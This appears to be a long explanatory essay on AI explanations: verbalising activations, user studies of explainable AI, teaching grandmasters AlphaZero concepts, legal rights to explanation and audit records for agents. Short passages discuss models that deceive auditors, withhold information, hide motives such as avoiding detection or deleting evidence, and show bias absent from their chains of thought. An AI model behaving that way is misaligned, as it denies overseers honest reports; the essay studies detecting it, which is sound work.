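Combining the first three changes improved most results, but not those on the test with the black squares, where the description had to reveal whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suspect that activations contain little information of this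 kind, in which case a better verbaliser wouldn't help.

Dingeto instead proposes changing the model's ordinary training so that the model also learns to keep certain content, chosen in advance, readable by simple probes. A new probe can then check a description's claims about that content. When Dingeto edited descriptions to make them false but kept their rebuilding score good, the probe still told true from false with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.51, roughly chance, for a model without the extra training. This worked on a language model with only 160 million weights. Developers would also have to know beforehand what to keep readable, and an auditor interested in that content could use the probe without the description.

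Šekrst and Geld would keep the autoencoders but change how people report their output. They want reports to put the identifying and explanatory parts of a description in separate fields, with the known rate of false claims beside them. They also want stricter checks where a mistake would do more harm. To test an explanatory claim, researchers could edit it, rebuild the activation and steer the model with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment. If the edit doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the claim stays unverified. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) likewise treats a description as a candidate until an intervention changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

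This proposal also weakens their objection that an auditor has no independent check on claims about hidden motives, such as "the model is trying to avoid detection". She could edit the claim, steer the model with the edited version and see whether the model stops deleting evidence. If it did, that wouldn't prove the model had that motive, but it could be enough reason to delay a release.

### A model that teaches its user

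A description is the same for every reader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should instead adapt its explanation to each person through conversation. The paper defines agentic interpretability as a process in which the model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it over many exchanges. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and the person gradually forms a more accurate idea of how it works.

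Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples. A model given the whole history of a software project could suggest explanations its developers had overlooked. Another could detect that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set puzzles that introduce an unfamiliar idea in small steps. Researchers have already taught grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program. Kim and colleagues also mention adding a new word to a model's vocabulary for a concept people don't have, such as the model's own notion of a "good" answer, so that people and the model can discuss it.

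They acknowledge that the teacher has to cooperate. A deceptive model could withhold information, so they think methods that inspect the internals may be a better fit for safety-critical work. They suggest that researchers could still question a suspect model by altering its internals while it explains what is changing, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could measure.

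Conversational explanations are difficult to evaluate because each person's questions and misunderstandings shape the explanation, so researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or change one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for some users and measuring results outside the conversation, such as whether developers fix faults faster. They also recommend that the model write a summary at the end, because the conversation otherwise leaves the user's colleagues nothing to inspect.

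Such results would show whether the teaching was useful, but not whether it was faithful. A model that can predict what confuses a listener can explain itself more clearly, but the same ability can make a mistaken explanation more convincing. To test what users have learned, researchers would have to ask them to predict the model's behaviour on new cases, then compare their predictions with what the model does.

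### Who could use an explanation in words

If the triage network were a language model, its developer would benefit most from an autoencoder. He could run it on the notes of patients with dangerously low ratings, look for recurring themes, and check them against the training data. A false lead would waste an afternoon. The auditor could do the same if she had no particular suspicion. If she did suspect something specific, she could ask an oracle about it. She should confirm any important finding with an experiment before including it in her report.

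The doctor would more likely see a chain of thought. If it didn't mention sweating, he could notice the gap and examine the patient again, whether or not the text reflected the system's computation. Accepting a low rating because the reasoning sounded sensible would be riskier. A conversation might suit him better during training, when he has time to learn which kinds of patient the system tends to misjudge, provided the hospital has checked those lessons against its records.

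The patient needs none of these tools, because the hospital can answer her question by rerunning the corrected record.

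## Do explanations improve the judgement of doctors, scientists and other experts?

The emergency doctor has a harder problem than the patient, because he must decide whether to follow a rating before anyone knows if it is right. An explanation helps him if he makes better decisions with it than he would with the rating alone. Researchers can't get a fresh decision by showing a doctor the same patient twice, so they often compare two similar groups of people, one with the explanation and one without.

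### More trust without better decisions

Suppose the doctor only has to choose between "urgent" and "can wait", so whenever he and the network disagree, one of them must be right. Say they disagree on 100 patients, each is right on 50 of them, and the doctor switches to the network's answer 40% of the time, whether or not it is correct.

correct decisions = (network right × share switched) + (network wrong × share not switched)

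When the doctor switches to the network's answer 40% of the time, regardless of who is right, he gets 50 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.6 = 50 patients right. The vendor then adds a fluent explanation, and he switches 70% of the time, again regardless of who is right. He still gets 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.3 = 50 patients right, so the explanation has made him trust the network much more without improving his decisions. If it had raised his switching to 70% only when the network was right, he would have got 35 + 30 = 65 patients right.

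When the network is right more often than the doctor, the same indiscriminate rise in trust can be mistaken for evidence that explanations work. If the network is right about 60 of the 100, the doctor goes from 48 correct decisions to 54. But he would have got 60 right by always following the network, so a good study also has to report how well the network does alone.

### Which inputs counted most

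According to *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…*, most experiments on AI decision support have tested explanations based on input features, and the evidence that these explanations improve accuracy is inconclusive. The usual form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output.

SHAP, one of the most cited methods, calculates these scores by adding the inputs in different orders. Suppose a network estimates an average patient's risk of heart attack at 10%. For one particular patient, its estimate is 20% if it receives only her age, 30% if it receives only the fact that she is sweating, and 60% if it receives both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 20 points. Sweating adds 20 or 40, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%.

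Saliency maps are similar explanations for images. One common version colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would change the output, so the radiologist sees a bright patch on the scan. The map shows where the network was sensitive but not what it found there. Orgad and colleagues think a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of pixels doesn't show.

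### The average effect is small

The most thorough comparison so far comes from Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies. In each study, people made a series of choices with right and wrong answers, and researchers counted the share they got right. Haag expressed the results as standardised differences:

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

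If people typically get 70% right, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means an extra 5 points. The table gives the pooled effects. The last three rows group the studies in the second comparison by how likely their design was to bias their results.

| Comparison | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and explanation, against no help (4,589 people) | 0.52 | Yes |
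| AI answer and explanation, against AI answer alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | Yes |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |

The large effect in the first row combines the benefit of the explanation with that of the AI's answer. The second row isolates the effect of the explanation, which is 0.09 and would amount to just under one percentage point in the example above. This may be an overestimate, because the weaker studies reported larger gains. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

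Most of the variation between studies came from five unusual results, and removing them left the near-zero average almost unchanged. The average therefore doesn't seem to be mainly the result of large benefits in some studies cancelling out large harms in others. The type of explanation also made no significant difference, whether people received feature attributions, similar past cases, or counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the answer.

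Explanations seem more likely to help with some tasks than others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's ability to detect deception. They helped very little when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they offered hardly any useful information that people weren't already using. The paper estimates that ideal use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other, compared with the AI's answer alone. So an explanation has a better chance of helping if it draws attention to evidence the person would otherwise have missed. The triage doctor already knows that jaw pain matters, so highlighting those words wouldn't add much. An explanation could help him more by showing that the network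 never received the note about sweating, which he doesn't know.

### What people do with an explanation

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the average is so low. In its online experiment, 283 non-specialists predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students from a table of grades, family background and other details. They made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the AI's suggestion, while the others also saw a feature attribution, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or written text.

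Participants got 65.5% of their first choices right and 72.3% of their final ones. These figures include the group without explanations, and the improvement only brought people up to about the AI's own accuracy of 73%. The cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice are more informative.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
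| All | 48% | 34% |
| No experience with AI, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience who read text explanations behaved almost exactly like the doctor in the worked example. The texts were very persuasive but barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with experience did better with the same texts, but the bar charts swayed them slightly more often when the AI was wrong. All three formats contained the same kind of information about which features mattered, so presentation alone can affect how much people trust an answer.

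Spillner and colleagues had planned a different analysis and explored these data after noticing how little time people spent on the explanations. The figures for the smaller groups are descriptive, and repeating the experiment might well produce different ones. The evidence that participants paid little attention is stronger. The researchers had hidden an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those shown it missed it. This was the easiest case in the set, and all of them had already made the same choice as the AI. Participants also spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. They evidently treated the explanation as something to consult when they and the AI disagreed.

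That is a sensible way to save time, but it misses mistakes that the doctor and the network both make. If the doctor also thinks that the 58-year-old woman has a dental problem, he has no reason to read the network's explanation of its level 4 rating, even though a second look would matter most for her.

### From volunteers to doctors

A doctor knows more than an online volunteer and has more at stake, so these results may not carry over to a hospital. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither results from simplified tasks nor people's own opinions of an explanation predicted how they performed on the real decision. A hospital therefore can't rely on a test with volunteers, or on a survey asking its doctors whether the explanations helped.

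Spillner and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on clinical imaging, in which the AI gave a recommendation and a confidence score. People who recorded their own judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI than people who saw its recommendation immediately. The experiment varied the order of the steps, so it doesn't show whether an explanation of the AI's reasons would have helped. But a hospital could change the order more easily than it could improve the explanations. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, measures that made people think before accepting an answer, including recording their own judgement first, reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, although participants liked these measures less.

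Deciding first may also lead people to keep a wrong answer when the AI is right. In the student experiment, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. The triage hospital could measure both effects by having some doctors record a level before they see the network's, and comparing their decisions with the patients' final diagnoses.

### Testing mechanistic explanations on people

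Haag's meta-analysis covers explanations based on inputs and examples, so it doesn't settle whether circuits, SAE features or descriptions of activations would help people more. These methods could in principle reveal a wrong step in the network's computation that a feature attribution misses, but a doctor would still have to recognise within a few seconds that the step is wrong.

Barez and colleagues propose four tasks for testing such explanations:

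- **Prediction:** people read an explanation of part of a model and predict what the model will do with new inputs.
- **Identification:** they look at an error and try to find its cause, while researchers record their accuracy and the time they take.
- **Intervention:** they suggest a repair, and researchers check whether it works.
- **Agreement:** several people interpret the same material, such as the texts that most activate a feature, and researchers compare their interpretations with one another and with a machine's.

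The score for the prediction task is the gain in accuracy from the explanation. If auditors correctly predict 60% of the triage network's ratings without a circuit diagram and 75% with one, the score is 0.15. For repairs, researchers likewise compare success rates with and without the explanation. For agreement, they can use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

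These tasks suit the auditor, who wants to anticipate how the network will treat new patients, and the developer, who wants to repair it. But the doctor has to make a decision about a patient, and someone can predict a model accurately without knowing when to overrule it. Haag left out studies in which people only predicted a model's answers, because they measure something different. So before giving doctors a mechanistic explanation, researchers should also count correct decisions about patients. They should give the comparison group useful information too, perhaps the network's error rate for similar cases, since almost any relevant information might be better than none.

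Agreement is the weakest of the four measures, because two readers can agree on a label that helps neither of them. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still make consistent feature descriptions a priority for human studies of SAEs. They also warn that studies with people are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in another field, or the reverse.

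People who develop explanations seldom run user studies. Of the 34 practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, four had run one, while 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge. That comparison can catch nonsense, but it counts against any explanation that surprises the expert, and scientists may want to study a network because it has learned something they don't know.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

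The best evidence that experts can learn from a network's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game without human examples and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

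The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in its training. For each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and some worse ones that its search had considered, and recorded the network's activations along each. Then they looked for a direction v that separated the two at every step:

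v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

Here z is the activation after a given number of moves, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Among the directions that met this condition, the researchers chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. If the preferred line gives (3, 5, 1) and a worse one gives (1, 5, 2), the direction (1, 0, 0) separates them using only the first number, with a product of 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the worse one.

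This produced many directions, and some of them fitted only a single position or described ideas that players already had. The researchers used two filters to remove these:

1. **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fitted the direction and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
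2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in the network's activations, first using AlphaZero's games and then games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

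| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). In one puzzle from the first round, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would want to chase it with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king position just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

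### How much the chess result proves

All four players improved, though the fourth barely did. Scores rose for only 8 of the 13 concepts and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it appears. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

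The grandmasters may also have improved because studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions led them to look for stranger moves, rather than because they learned the particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. Practice with the format could also have helped, and some of the new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random.

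When the researchers taught the student networks, they trained some of them on random AlphaZero positions for comparison. They gave no grandmaster an equivalent lesson, so we don't know whether searching the network's internals added anything to the ordinary practice of studying a stronger player's games. That lesson would be the fair baseline, and it would take a few more days of the grandmasters' time.

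The researchers used the network's internals to choose examples, and the grandmasters drew their own lessons from the moves. The grandmasters never saw a direction, an activation or even a name for a concept. An expert can therefore benefit from mechanistic work without learning its methods. However, nobody can say exactly what the players learned. The researchers described some of the concepts but warn that these descriptions may be incomplete.

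### From chess to medicine

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to check there than in science or medicine. AlphaZero's strength gives players good reason to accept its moves as correct, but doctors have no such assurance that a medical network is right about what causes a disease.

Suppose researchers trained a network to predict heart attacks from blood tests and found that it relied on an unfamiliar combination of two proteins. Steering or patching could show that the combination affects the network's prediction, but not that it is a warning sign in patients generally. Perhaps one hospital orders both tests only for patients its doctors are already worried about, and the network is using the results as a sign of that worry. To establish a new warning sign, the researchers would have to measure the two proteins in patients from other hospitals and check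 that they predict heart attacks without the network. Showing that the proteins help cause heart attacks would require laboratory work or a trial.

Orgad and colleagues similarly distinguish between proposing an action and demonstrating that it is useful. They count the chess study among the work that has done both, but list several approaches to verifying scientific models as concrete proposals that have not yet been shown to be useful.

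### Learning from a model and checking its answers

The grandmasters and the participants in the student experiment used AI quite differently. The participants had seconds to decide whether one suggestion was wrong. To use an explanation for this, they had to spot a bad reason in it, but a feature attribution can look equally sensible whether the answer is right or wrong. The grandmasters had time to analyse many examples of an idea, so if one misled them, others could correct the impression. Afterwards, they had to use the idea without AlphaZero's help.

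An explanation's faithfulness also matters less when doctors use it to learn. A doctor who studies a false pattern during training can test it against old cases with known diagnoses and drop it if it fails. But if he relies on a false explanation of one rating, he may harm a patient before anyone finds out.

Haag's meta-analysis excluded studies in which people received explanations only after a task, as preparation for the next one, so its small average is little evidence about this use. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues for paying more attention to it. A direct test would teach two groups of doctors with the same cases and diagnoses, give only one group the network's explanations, and then have both groups assess new patients without the network.

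People can also learn a model's mistakes. Players could safely learn from AlphaZero because it played better than they did. But a young doctor who learned from the triage network would come to believe that jaw pain usually means a bad tooth, and might still believe it long after the hospital had replaced the network. Before using the network for training, the hospital would have to find out for which patients the network's ratings are more accurate than the doctors', and teach only from those cases.

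## What explanation can a person affected by an automated decision, or a regulator, use?

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a woman a loan. She wants to know whether the refusal was lawful and what she would have to change to get a different answer. Her own record may be enough to show that paying off a debt would help. But someone usually has to compare many applicants to find out whether the bank treats women worse than men, and she can't do that herself. European and American laws mostly help her learn the reasons for her own refusal and leave the comparison to regulators.

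### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

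A lender can't avoid these rules by having another company calculate the score. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a 2023 ruling held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Article 15 includes a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit agency told her little except that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

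The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person affected could understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. For a credit profile, an Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

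The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. The triage vendor's sentence about pulse and blood pressure would fail this test, however clear it was. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would probably also be inadequate, because a patient couldn't follow it.

The customer still has to find out whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice didn't give customers an automatic right to all of this. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may receive. So in some cases only a judge or regulator can check the explanation.

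### A second right that nobody can use yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human has the final say. The European Commission's consolidated text lets an affected person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The Act's list also includes emergency triage systems.

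The 58-year-old woman with jaw pain might therefore learn that the network did not receive the note about her sweating, that it suggested level 4, and that a nurse accepted the suggestion. The hospital could tell her this from its own records, without examining the network's internals.

However, the right has no practical effect yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that a recent amendment left this date unchanged. But under that amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides about the original proposal for the amendment, explains that Article 86 can't have any practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. The final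 law postpones the same rules, so this reasoning still holds.

The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that starts using its network in 2027 and never significantly changes the design might therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86.

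An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may add little to the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the refusal was fully automated, the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR, which she can use now.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give an applicant the principal reasons for refusing her credit or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be specific, so "you did not reach our minimum score" isn't enough. But the official commentary on the regulation advises against listing more than four, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

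Suppose the bank used this simple formula, with money in thousands:

score = income + 4 × years in current job − 2 × debt

It approves anyone who scores at least 40. The applicant earns 40, has been in her job for two years and owes 10, so she scores 40 + 8 − 20 = 28.

One method in the commentary compares her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people earn 44, have spent four years in their jobs and owe 9, which gives them 44 + 16 − 18 = 42 points. She is 8 points behind on time in her job, 4 on income and 2 on debt, so the bank might give "length of employment" and "income" as its reasons. This comparison is a simple form of feature attribution. She learns from it which factors hurt her application but not how much longer she would need to stay in her job.

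| Legal right | Form of explanation | Can applicants use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, European Union | The procedure and principles actually applied, possibly as changes that would alter the result | Yes, for fully automated decisions |
| AI Act, Article 86, European Union | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, December 2027 at the earliest |
| Regulation B, United States | The principal reasons for the refusal | Yes |

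The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed Regulation B in July 2026. The duty to give reasons isn't among the three major changes listed by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the new rule. One of those changes is that the bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't prohibit disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but harms a protected group. It is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). If they do, a gap between women's and men's refusal rates will be less useful for a claim under the Act, and evidence that the bank's model uses sex itself will matter more.

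### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in 2018, partly because a company can give one without revealing how its model works. A program looks for the record most similar to hers that the model would approve:

x* = the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) = "approve"

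Here x is her record, x′ is an altered copy, f is the model and d is the distance between the two records. To compare years with money, the program can divide each change by the typical spread of that factor among applicants (s) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ

Suppose the spreads are 15 for income, 5 for years in the job and 5 for debt. Each change in the table adds the 12 points she needs.

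| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| 3 more years in her job | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |
| 12 more income | 12 / 15 = 0.8 |
| 6 less debt | 6 / 5 = 1.2 |

The program would therefore show her the message, "You would have got the loan if you had been in your job for five years instead of two." A neural network can't be reduced to a short equation that the program could solve, so the program can instead try many altered versions of her record and keep the one closest to the original that the network approves. Anyone who can run the network can check the answer, so it is faithful in that limited sense.

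### True answers that don't help

All three changes in the table would get her the loan, and so would many combinations, such as earning 4 more and owing 4 less. The program selected years in her job only because of the spreads. If the spread for years had been 3, that change would have had a distance of 1, and the program would have selected higher earnings instead. She might have enough savings to pay off part of her debt tomorrow, but the formula ranks that change last, so giving her several options would be more useful.

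The bank can also choose which true answer to give. If its model also used her postcode, the bank could tell her about her job and never mention the postcode. The European ruling offers some protection, because she has a right to know which of her data the company used.

Some changes that would get a person approved are impossible, such as becoming younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu addressed this in 2019 by searching only among changes a person can make. Such a search can also show that someone has no realistic way to get approval, which a regulator would want to know.

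Even changes she can make may have side effects. If she finds a new job that pays 52, her time in the job falls to zero and her score is 52 + 0 − 20 = 32, so the bank will refuse her again. She would need to earn 60 in the new job to be approved. The bank may also replace its model while she waits three years to qualify.

Counterfactuals are weaker still as evidence that a refusal was lawful. If changing "female" to "male" in her record turned the refusal into an approval, she would have a strong case. But if it made no difference, the bank might still disadvantage women through another factor, such as time in their current job, which may be shorter for mothers who left work to care for children.

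### Using a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people shouldn't have to depend on separate explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She would require organisations to use an inherently interpretable model wherever one performs as well as a black box. Her main reason is that a separate explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, it would be the same model. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

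The bank's formula is a very simple interpretable model, so the applicant can work out all her options with a calculator and see that sex isn't one of the inputs. Readable models also help developers find mistakes. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. Hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, so more of them survived. The developers could find this pattern and remove it before the model put anyone at risk.

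Many people assume that readable models are less accurate. For tabular data, such as loan records, there is good evidence that the cost is usually small:

- Rudin reports that three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret.
- For a 2018 competition on credit risk, her group built a readable model that was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with.
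- Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven readable models of one family with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

These results don't guarantee that a readable model will perform as well on a particular bank's data, and a small difference in accuracy could matter to a bank that makes millions of loans. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) raises the more practical objection that lenders and insurers often lack the expertise to build a good interpretable model, so their realistic options are basic models that aren't competitive, such as decision trees, or ready-made neural networks. This explains why the industry uses black boxes, but it is a weak reason to accept them. Regulators could change lenders' incentives by requiring them to show that they had tried a readable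 model.

### Adding readable concepts to images and text

A simple formula can't work directly on an X-ray, since a single pixel means very little. Koh and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by splitting a network in two:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, g, turns an image into scores for concepts that people chose in advance. The second part, f, makes its prediction from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts included bone spurs, and the prediction was the severity of arthritis. On the tasks tested, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary network.

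If the triage network worked this way, it might pass on "jaw pain: yes, nausea: yes, sweating: no" and suggest level 4. The doctor could change "sweating" to "yes" and see the suggestion change to level 2. But to build such a network, someone would have to choose the concepts and label thousands of old notes.

The first part of the model would also remain a black box. Madsen and colleagues point out that only part of the network is readable in several supposedly interpretable designs. Researchers have also found that concept scores can carry extra information. A score of 0.83 for sweating instead of 0.87 might give the second part information about the patient's sex, even though the doctor would read both scores as "yes".

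### Attempts to build readable language models

Language models are the hardest case. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build interpretable alternatives to many modern models. OpenAI's sparse models are one attempt, but they require a lot of computing.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built models that classified text using readable concept scores and performed about as well as ordinary models. Generating text was harder because a few concepts, such as "positive review", don't determine the next word. The researchers therefore added unlabelled neurons and trained them to contain as little information as possible about the labelled concepts. Users could make the writing more positive by changing a score, but much of the computation remained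 unexplained.

In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that uses far more concepts. Its developers labelled some of these concepts before training. The model formed others during training, and people still have to work out what those mean, much as they do with SAE features.

A company that wants a general chatbot therefore can't yet choose an interpretable model of similar ability. But a bank doesn't need a chatbot to decide on loans. It could use a language model to copy figures from payslips, have an employee or the applicant check them, and make the decision with a readable formula. The language model might still copy some figures wrongly, but a person can correct them.

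### What regulators can learn from outputs

Some audit laws require no access to a model's internals. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who use certain automated hiring tools need an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so the audit shows the difference but not whether it is acceptable.

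Such an audit depends on knowing which group each person belongs to, and companies often lack this information or may not be allowed to use it. The Digital Omnibus makes these audits easier in Europe by letting companies process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

Auditors can also measure only the differences they think to look for. Madsen and colleagues describe a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer but accepted only candidates with programming experience. In another case, applicants for a clerk's job were rejected if they didn't mention polishing floors. A standard list of protected groups wouldn't include these applicants. An explanation might alert an auditor to such a rule, and she could then count how many people it had excluded.

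### What the internals add for a regulator

A circuit diagram for one applicant is little use to policymakers, who need the system-wide summaries that Orgad and colleagues describe. A 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks comes closer to what they need. When the researchers added realistic details about an employer to the prompt, language models screening job applicants showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of women and Black candidates. The models' chains of thought showed no sign of this bias. Removing directions for race and sex from the models' activations reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points.

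The researchers found the bias by comparing outputs, as any outside auditor could have done. Access to activations helped them reduce it. A regulator could ask a company to make a similar repair but would still measure the result by running the applications again.

It is much harder to prove that a model doesn't use a prohibited factor. If an auditor changes only the sex in 3,000 randomly chosen loan records and no decision changes, a standard rule gives an upper limit:

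highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of tests = 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The auditor can be about 95% confident that the change would affect fewer than one in 1,000 similar applicants. This evidence is useful but doesn't cover different applicants or other factors that stand in for sex. Searching the activations can't settle those cases, because a probe or SAE may miss a factor that the network uses. With the bank's readable formula, she could rule out direct use of sex in a few seconds and spend her time on the factors that stand in for it.

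Regulators, like other outsiders, also need access to the model. The Digital Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office appoint outside auditors and order companies to explain their systems and give it access to them. These powers could extend to weights and activations. But they mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that are part of a very large online platform. National authorities would normally oversee the bank's credit network.

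### Keeping a record of what an agent did

Suppose the bank replaces its network with an agent that requests credit reports, reads documents and sends the final letter. The agent could refuse the applicant because it fetched the report of another woman with the same name. An explanation of its internals might correctly identify "high debt" as the reason without revealing that the debt belonged to someone else. A record of the agent's inputs, tool calls and approvals would show the mistake.

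There is therefore a good case for prioritizing such records over accounts of internal reasoning when the goal is accountability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), lists inadequate audit trails and unclear responsibility among the ways agents can fail. A log entry for a credit report is direct evidence that the agent requested it, whereas any written reasoning in the record, like other chains of thought, is only a claim to check.

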